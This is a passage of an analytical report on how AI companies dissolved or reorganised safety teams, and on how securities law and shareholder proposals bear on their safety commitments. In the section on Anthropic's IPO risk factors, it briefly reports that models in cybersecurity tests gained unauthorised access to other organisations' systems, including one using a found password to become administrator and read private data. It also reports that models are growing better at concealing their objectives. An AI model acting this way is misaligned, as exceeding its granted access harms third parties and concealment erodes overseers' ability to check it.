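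Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that safety required a tight feedback loop and "rigorous testing". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theories about future models to testing models in development. OpenAI's own testing that month reflected poorly on the new approach. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had given staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launching it in May.

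### Did OpenAI break the promise?

That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honour the 20% commitment or, if it did not plan to, what share of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the commitment, NDTV reported, and Altman wrote that the commitment applied to "safety efforts across the entire company".

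The original announcement supports part of that defence. In it, OpenAI dedicated the computing to a problem rather than to a team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so closing that one team did not in itself break the promise.

OpenAI's announcement promised 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023, and only for controlling superintelligent AI. It described the new team's work as additional to the company's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Altman's version left out the July 2023 limit, which made the promise sound larger. It would also let the company count those existing efforts, making the promise easier to keep.

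OpenAI could still keep the promise as originally worded, because the four years end in July 2027. Its computing power has grown so much that a fifth of what it had in 2023 is probably a small part of what it uses now. Outsiders would struggle to check, because OpenAI has apparently never published the 2023 total or how much it has used towards the promise. The evidence therefore doesn't prove a breach, but it does show that the team most people associated with the promise did not get the computing power it needed, and that OpenAI closed the team with more than three of the four years left.

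### Other teams that closed, split or moved

Microsoft dismantled its ethics and society team in stages. According to 80 Level, the team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft reassigned most of them, leaving around seven. John Montgomery, a vice president, told those who remained that the team was "evolving". In March 2023 Microsoft laid them off as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A list of dissolved teams would give the March date, but the team had already lost more than three-quarters of its members by then.

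The table covers the other known cases. For comparison, it includes two Google teams that moved without closing.

| Team | Date | Responsibility | Where people and duties went | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Applying Microsoft's AI principles to product design | Most staff had moved to other teams; Microsoft laid off the rest and kept its Office of Responsible AI | Product teams now had their own people accountable for the principles |
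| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Studying and reducing harm from Meta's AI | Mostly to the generative AI product group, the rest to AI infrastructure | Staff would be closer to the products |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Staff spread among other teams | A statement supporting its leader's decision to leave |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Seven staff moved to other teams | A new post for its leader |
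| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 (disputed) | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Separate leaders for each type of risk, under the head of safety | The team still exists and only its head has changed |
| Google, Responsible AI research | 2024 | Research on responsible AI | Into Google DeepMind | Staff would be closer to those building the models |
| Google DeepMind, responsibility | 2026 | Responsible development of AI | About 90 people moved to global affairs | Part of a wider overhaul of the unit |

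Most of these teams gave advice or set standards and had no specific public promise to carry out. Microsoft closed its ethics team four months before the White House commitments, when it had made few safety commitments for the closure to endanger. Preparedness is the exception, because OpenAI promises specific tests and safeguards in its Preparedness Framework, and somebody has to provide them.

Losing an advisory team can still matter, since its members may be the first to notice that a company is at risk of breaking a promise. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, the team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to do independent policy research. In a statement quoted by NBC DFW, OpenAI said it was confident that he would "continue to raise the bar" for policymaking from outside the company. One policy researcher resigned soon afterwards, telling colleagues that she could not see a place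 at OpenAI for her kind of work.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment first. An OpenAI spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget also corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had come from Anthropic in February and now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

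Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas now divide the work. They disagree about whether people working on the same subject are still a team when they no longer have their own leader. In its original article, TNW objected that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain can in principle bring the parts together, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, so there may no longer be anyone whose full-time job is to watch for catastrophic risks as a whole.

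The *OpenAI Report Card* still counted Preparedness among four dissolved teams in October, without mentioning the denial in its summary. It also placed the change just before the Hugging Face breach. If the Financial Times' date is right, the reorganisation came about two weeks after the breach and cannot have caused it.

OpenAI had made a bigger change earlier in July. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain became his interim replacement. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation under a research leader.

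### Can spreading out the staff help?

Companies often defend these changes by arguing that safety staff achieve more when they work beside the people who build the models. The argument has independent support. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. TNW adds that a central team's warnings can get filed and forgotten because the people writing them are far from the people who could act on them.

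These are good reasons to spread safety work across product teams when a product needs it. Engineers who train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests have to know how the chatbot works, and its developers want the result too. These reasons apply less well to Superalignment, which studied how to control models that did not yet exist. No product team needed its findings for the next launch, so researchers who joined one would have had trouble justifying time spent on this research.

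It also applies less well to people whose job includes saying no. A tester who reports to the manager of a launch and objects to it disappoints the person who decides on promotions. Microsoft seems to have recognised this, because in the year it closed its ethics team, it also promised that experts outside its product teams would test high-risk systems before release. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, had wondered whether the company thought it possible to focus too much on AI ethics, but the later promise suggests that Microsoft still wanted some independent checks.

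A company can combine the two arrangements by placing most safety staff in product teams and keeping a small central group with its own budget and the right to delay a launch. OpenAI's present arrangement could work this way if Jain has both that budget and that right, but the company has not said whether she does.

### Telling a transfer from a loss

A company's claim that it has moved a team's work elsewhere is easiest to check when it names a successor. For Superalignment, OpenAI named its co-founder John Schulman, who became the scientific lead for alignment work but left within three months. That August, Fortune (2024) listed him among a series of departing safety researchers and reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, and his figure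 is rough, but it suggests that safety work transferred in a reorganisation can still be lost as the reassigned staff leave. Such transfers are therefore worth checking again after six months or a year.

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, was to become the company's chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, but by August he had left too. OpenAI does not seem to have named anyone to take over the team's original job.

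An unchanged budget would be better evidence that safety work continued than a successor team's name, since a team without staff or computing can do little. None of these companies regularly publishes what it spends on each kind of safety work. Superalignment's budget became known only because several people risked losing valuable shares to talk about it. Even before the team closed, the budget was far below what they had expected.

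Publications are easier to follow, but they lag behind the work. Superalignment published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, less than six months after OpenAI announced the team. Papers that appear shortly after a team closes may likewise report research it had already finished. A new project that the old team had not begun is a better sign of transfer. If a company publishes safety documents for each model, outsiders can also check them for missing tests.

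Deadlines and required decisions are harder to fake, and for Preparedness they give mixed evidence. OpenAI warned about Astra and paused training in August, soon after the team's reported breakup. Evidently, somebody was still doing the assessments and managers were listening, which supports OpenAI's claim that the work continued. The overdue update of the Preparedness Framework suggests the opposite, but OpenAI had already neglected the update while the team still had its own head.

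### Did anyone above the managers intervene?

OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the business when the company closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The nonprofit still had its powers over safety when OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment and changed Preparedness. Nothing public indicates that its board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) approved, delayed or reversed any of these decisions.

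The board created the committee later in May 2024, too late to have prevented Superalignment's dissolution. The Information reported that Altman was one of its first four members, so appealing to it against his decisions would have been awkward. By October 2024 the committee had gained the power to delay releases and no longer included him, but AGI Readiness still closed.

The committee had more reason to act in 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee's remit includes the company's safety and security "processes and practices", which could easily cover who assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI has not said whether the committee's approval right covers a reorganisation. The committee's two known formal interventions both concerned model releases. A committee without its own staff would probably also struggle to notice that a team's quarterly computing budget had shrunk.

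There seem to be no reports of Anthropic dissolving a safety team, so its Trust has had no known occasion to act. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research soon after leaving OpenAI. This is modestly favourable to Anthropic, but the company could have merged a small team without anyone outside hearing of it. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had only seven employees, and the public learned of its end weeks later from a journalist.

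Microsoft, Meta and Google had no mission-protecting body that could have objected to the reorganisations. OpenAI's safety teams survived no better than theirs, though they should have if structure protected them. The companies' reporting lines have also grown more alike. Glaese at OpenAI, Koray Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind and Meta's Chief AI Officer each have responsibilities for both developing models and making them safe. This fits the prediction that competition pushes companies toward the same arrangements whatever their legal form, although OpenAI's committee can still overrule its managers and halt a release.

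The number of safety teams a company has dissolved is a poor measure of its commitment to safety, because a company has to create a team before it can dissolve one. OpenAI set up several with ambitious names and announced some of them publicly, so journalists noticed when they ended. xAI apparently never announced a team or a computing budget comparable to Superalignment's, so the lack of such a closure on its record does not mean it spent more on safety.

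It would be fairer to compare companies by the resources available for each promise. The White House study by Wang and colleagues included one such indicator, on trust and safety teams, which Google met but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. If a company disclosed the staff and computing behind each of its safety commitments every year, outsiders could see a decline before the team was dissolved.

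## Securities filings and shareholder proposals

Publicly traded companies have to disclose a great deal to investors, though not the staff and computing power behind each safety commitment. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, and they can use its annual meeting to ask for a change in its conduct. Private companies mostly avoid both pressures. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic are now publicly traded, while OpenAI is still private.

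### When a broken promise misleads investors

American securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about material facts, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision, but it does not make the company keep its promises. Shareholders who bought on the stock market normally have to show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it, that its managers knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the shareholders lost money when the truth came out. People who buy shares under a prospectus, the document offering the shares for sale, don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic therefore takes more legal risk with a claim in its prospectus than with the same claim on its website.

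Courts dismiss suits over puffery, the legal term for statements so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Hewlett-Packard promoted a code of ethics, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal inquiry found that he had violated the company's standards. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code expressed aspirations and did not amount to a claim that everyone obeyed it. The coal company Massey Energy, by contrast, gave investors figures on its accident rate. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors argued that Massey had misled them about safety. A judge let their case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million.

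A statement such as "we develop AI responsibly" is almost certainly puffery. A company's statement that it ran every test in its framework before releasing a particular model is a factual claim that investors could show to be false. xAI's promise of a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test is precise, but it concerns the future, so it misleads investors only if the company doesn't intend to keep it or is already breaking it. If SpaceX told investors that all its models met the limit while selling one that exceeded it, investors would have a specific false statement to sue over.

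Shareholders would still have to show that a skipped test mattered to them as investors. It is more likely to be material at Anthropic, which sells little besides its models and advertises their safety, than at Microsoft, where AI models are one business among many. Corporate structure matters here because of how much of the business is AI, rather than whether a trust or a charity controls it.

The law also lets a company openly withdraw a commitment. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight months before it filed its prospectus, so it had no such promise to misdescribe there. The threat of lawsuits may lead companies to make fewer specific promises, as SB 53 seems to. SB 53 also bans all frontier developers, including those not listed on a stock exchange, from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

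Investors do not yet seem to have won a case over an AI safety commitment, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has acted against false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay it a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of the technology. It is easier to prove that a firm lacks a technology it advertises than to prove that it tested one carelessly.

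### What the companies warn investors about

Prospectuses and annual reports list "risk factors", things that could harm the business. A company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of users' data as hypothetical when it knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some of it. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to end a suit over quarterly reports that left out a security flaw in its Google+ social network.

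Anthropic's risk factors avoid this mistake. The company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and accessed a person's private information. Anthropic had already published an account of such incidents in July, so the basic facts were public before the filing.

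By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also told investors that it may become less able to measure how well its models follow human intentions, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

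Anthropic made the risk warnings in its IPO filing under legal liability, and The State of AI, a website, argues that they therefore mean more than the company's earlier talk of danger. This is only partly right, because liability discourages a company from leaving out a risk it knows about, but there is little penalty for listing too many, and a long list helps the company defend itself later. The length of the section is therefore poor evidence of caution. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else. This is largely because the law is meant to protect people who buy shares.

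Anthropic also warns that its safety decisions may hurt its stock. An investor who has read this can hardly claim to have been deceived when the company delays a model, so the warning gives directors more freedom to keep a commitment, though it does not oblige them to. Mowshowitz titles a section on the prospectus "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he concludes that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

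Ordinary corporations have given investors similar warnings about cost. In November 2017 Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's shareholders that spending on security would significantly reduce profits. Alphabet and Microsoft have warned since 2018 or 2019 that flawed AI could damage their reputations or expose them to legal claims, and Meta has since added its own warnings. These companies describe AI safety mostly as a matter of product quality and liability. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to warn of such existential dangers when going public. If she is right, SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave no comparable warning when it listed in June. But Anthropic's founders have talked about these dangers for years, so their beliefs explain the difference at least as well as the company's legal form.

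### The complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its employees. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators. They also objected that a ban on criticising the company made no exception for reporting securities violations. They asked the SEC to review all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one.

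Under an SEC rule, no one, including a private company, may stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 for making departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. The rule matters for safety commitments because outsiders usually learn of broken promises from employees, as they did when OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

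OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure process. It had announced that change in May, after the news site Vox revealed that departing staff could lose valuable shares if they refused to sign. Journalists therefore probably deserve more credit for the change than the SEC, which has not publicly penalised OpenAI over the complaint. The case is also weak evidence about the effect of a listing, because the rule applied to OpenAI even though it was private.

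### How shareholders get a vote

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets small shareholders put proposals to a vote of all shareholders. Someone who has held $25,000 of a company's stock for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can submit a proposal of up to 500 words. The company must print it in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, unless one of the rule's exclusions applies. Most proposals are only recommendations, so the board may ignore even one that wins a majority. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Sykes, 2026), a history written for Congress, reports that shareholders have used the rule for social causes since the 1960s.

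For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they would not object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them on August 14, 2026 (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A month later, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes into state law. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) expects opponents to challenge any such change in court.

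If the SEC abolishes the rule, state law and each company's documents will determine whether shareholders can make proposals. Texas already lets some listed companies limit proposals to investors with $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes. SpaceX moved its incorporation there in 2024.

The staff's withdrawal has already made a difference at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. Alphabet gave notice of only one exclusion that year and Meta of none. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the staff's absence had not caused the chaos many feared, ESG Dive reports. But shareholders who disagree with an exclusion must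 now go to court, which costs far more than writing to the SEC. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

### What investors asked for

The first large group of shareholder proposals on AI came from Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm. It asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation (Fortune, 2024). Later filers ranged from church and ethical investment funds to conservative groups such as the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC).

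The table covers the main proposals on AI. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come mostly from Glass Lewis, *Meta AGM Results* and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings. The 2024 figures for Meta and Alphabet leave out the votes of founders and other insiders. They come from *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), an announcement by the campaign group Open MIC. "None known" means no public change appears to have resulted from the vote.

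| Company | Request | Votes in favour | Later change in conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation | 21% (December 2023) | Published its first responsible AI report in May 2024, but had promised it before the vote |
| Meta | Report on AI misinformation | 56.3% of independent votes (2024) | None known |
| Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 45.7% of independent votes (2024); 9.3% of all votes (2026) | None known |
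| Meta | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 9.9% (2025); 10.2% (2026) | None known |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.3% (2025); 12.2% (2026) | None known |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% (2026) | None known after the vote; had created a risk committee in October 2025 |
| Meta | Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% (2026) | None known |
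| Amazon | Explain how it will meet its climate commitments as AI uses more energy | 20.1% (2025); 18.4% (2026) | None known |
| Amazon | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% (2026) | None known |

None of these proposals is about testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing the results or holding back unsafe models, so the low votes can't show what investors think of safety commitments. Alphabet's audit committee proposal comes closest, since a board committee could check whether managers followed the company's safety framework. A Canadian church pension fund submitted it, and Alphabet's board replied that it already had technical expertise and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. Glass Lewis interprets the low vote as shareholders' reluctance to override a board without a clear problem to fix.

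The climate proposal would be a better model for anyone who wants to use the rule to enforce a safety promise, because shareholders asked each company only to explain how it would meet commitments it had already made (Insurance Journal, 2026). A similar proposal could ask Google to report on each promise in its Frontier Safety Framework, and the board would find it harder to call this interference with its business.

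Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The decline may reflect a change in the mix of proposals rather than less investor concern about AI. The number of proposals rose into double digits in 2026, and the newer ones covered subjects as different as water use and a workers' council. Support for the data proposal, which Meta and Alphabet shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026, barely changed.

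### Removing the founders' votes

Founders control most votes at Meta and Alphabet, so the official results don't show separately how other shareholders voted. If the founders all vote no, support among the other shareholders equals overall support divided by those shareholders' share of the votes cast.

At Meta in 2026, Zuckerberg held 60.8% of all possible votes but cast about 69% of those counted, because some other shareholders did not vote. The data proposal received 10.2% of the votes counted, equal to 33% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg. At Alphabet, the same proposal received 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast. Insiders hold almost all of the company's ten-vote shares, which carry 8.36 billion votes. Support was 38% if those votes are excluded. It was 31% if only Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's votes are excluded, because other people own some of the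 ten-vote shares.

| Company and proposal | Insiders' share of votes cast | Overall support | Support among the other votes | Most support possible if insiders vote no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, data proposal, 2026 | 69% | 10.2% | 33% | 31% |
| Alphabet, data proposal, 2026 | 68% | 12.2% | 38% | 32% |
| Anthropic, invented example, everyone votes | 50.1% | 15% | 30% | 49.9% |

These results are estimates, since neither Meta nor Alphabet publishes votes by class of share. The climate proposal offers a rough check, because Amazon has no controlling founder. The proposal got 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, and about 22% at Meta and 23% at Alphabet after the same adjustment. Outside investors in all three companies apparently have similar views.

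Founder control is therefore not the only reason AI proposals fail. The data proposal would have lost at both companies even without the founders' votes. A proposal to give every share one vote would have passed, with an estimated 85% of the other votes at Meta and 96% at Alphabet, so investors are evidently willing to oppose a founder when they care enough about the subject. Meta's 2024 misinformation proposal, with 56.3% of the non-founder votes, is the only AI request in the table that would probably have passed without the founder's votes.

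At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes. If everyone votes and the founders oppose a proposal, 15% overall support means 30% of the other votes. If only four-fifths of the other votes are cast, the founders' share rises to about 56%, and 15% overall support means 34% of the other votes cast. The founders also hold some of these other votes through ordinary shares, so support among outsiders would be higher still. Outsiders could not pass a proposal that the founders united against, but they could pass one if the founders split without a majority, because the Class F votes then follow the public's.

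Someone who first bought Anthropic stock at the November 2026 listing cannot use the one-year route until November 2027, so the first proposals from new public investors will probably come up at the 2028 annual meeting, if the rule still exists.

Neither lawsuits nor shareholder votes seem to have changed a safety commitment at any of these companies. The most likely exception is Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board cited in opposing the audit committee proposal. But Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee in 2025 to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust compliance. This suggests that a lawsuit can achieve more than a vote, though that suit was not about AI safety.

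### Does a listing speed up releases?

Public investors can push a company to release a model early without outvoting its founders, by selling their shares when it falls behind. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to keep employees who are partly paid in stock. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', although revenue still rose 45% in three months. The company now has to report its results every quarter, so a delay that loses customers will quickly show up in them.

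Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation (PBC). But CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading. Investors may approve of PBC status or, like the venture capitalists who fund smaller PBCs, expect it to cost them little.

The best evidence that preparing for a listing need not rush a company is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos from the public, declaring the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic was reportedly already planning to go public, and Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought its restraint could benefit the company in the long run. The decision was also good publicity for the model's abilities, and Anthropic gave selected organisations access.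 In June it launched a model of the same class to the public with additional safeguards. The delay was real but short, and it ended before the company had any public shareholders.

Investors can also punish a company for rushing. In February 2023, Google rushed to answer ChatGPT with a chatbot called Bard, which gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors could see that mistake immediately, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a company had skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Market pressure is therefore a poor safeguard against the dangers that safety frameworks cover.

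Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its new shareholders do. Mills reports that the company has committed about $750 billion to computing. Some agreements require minimum payments even if customers buy less than expected, and missing a payment could trigger defaults on others. However, Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, enough to absorb a delay of some months. The company made most of its computing commitments while it was private, so someone comparing its releases before and after November 2026 could easily mistake pressure from its suppliers for pressure from the stock market.

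Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures. Mills expects public investors to make that conflict worse. She may be right, but by early December Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about two weeks, too short a time to see a change in its releases.
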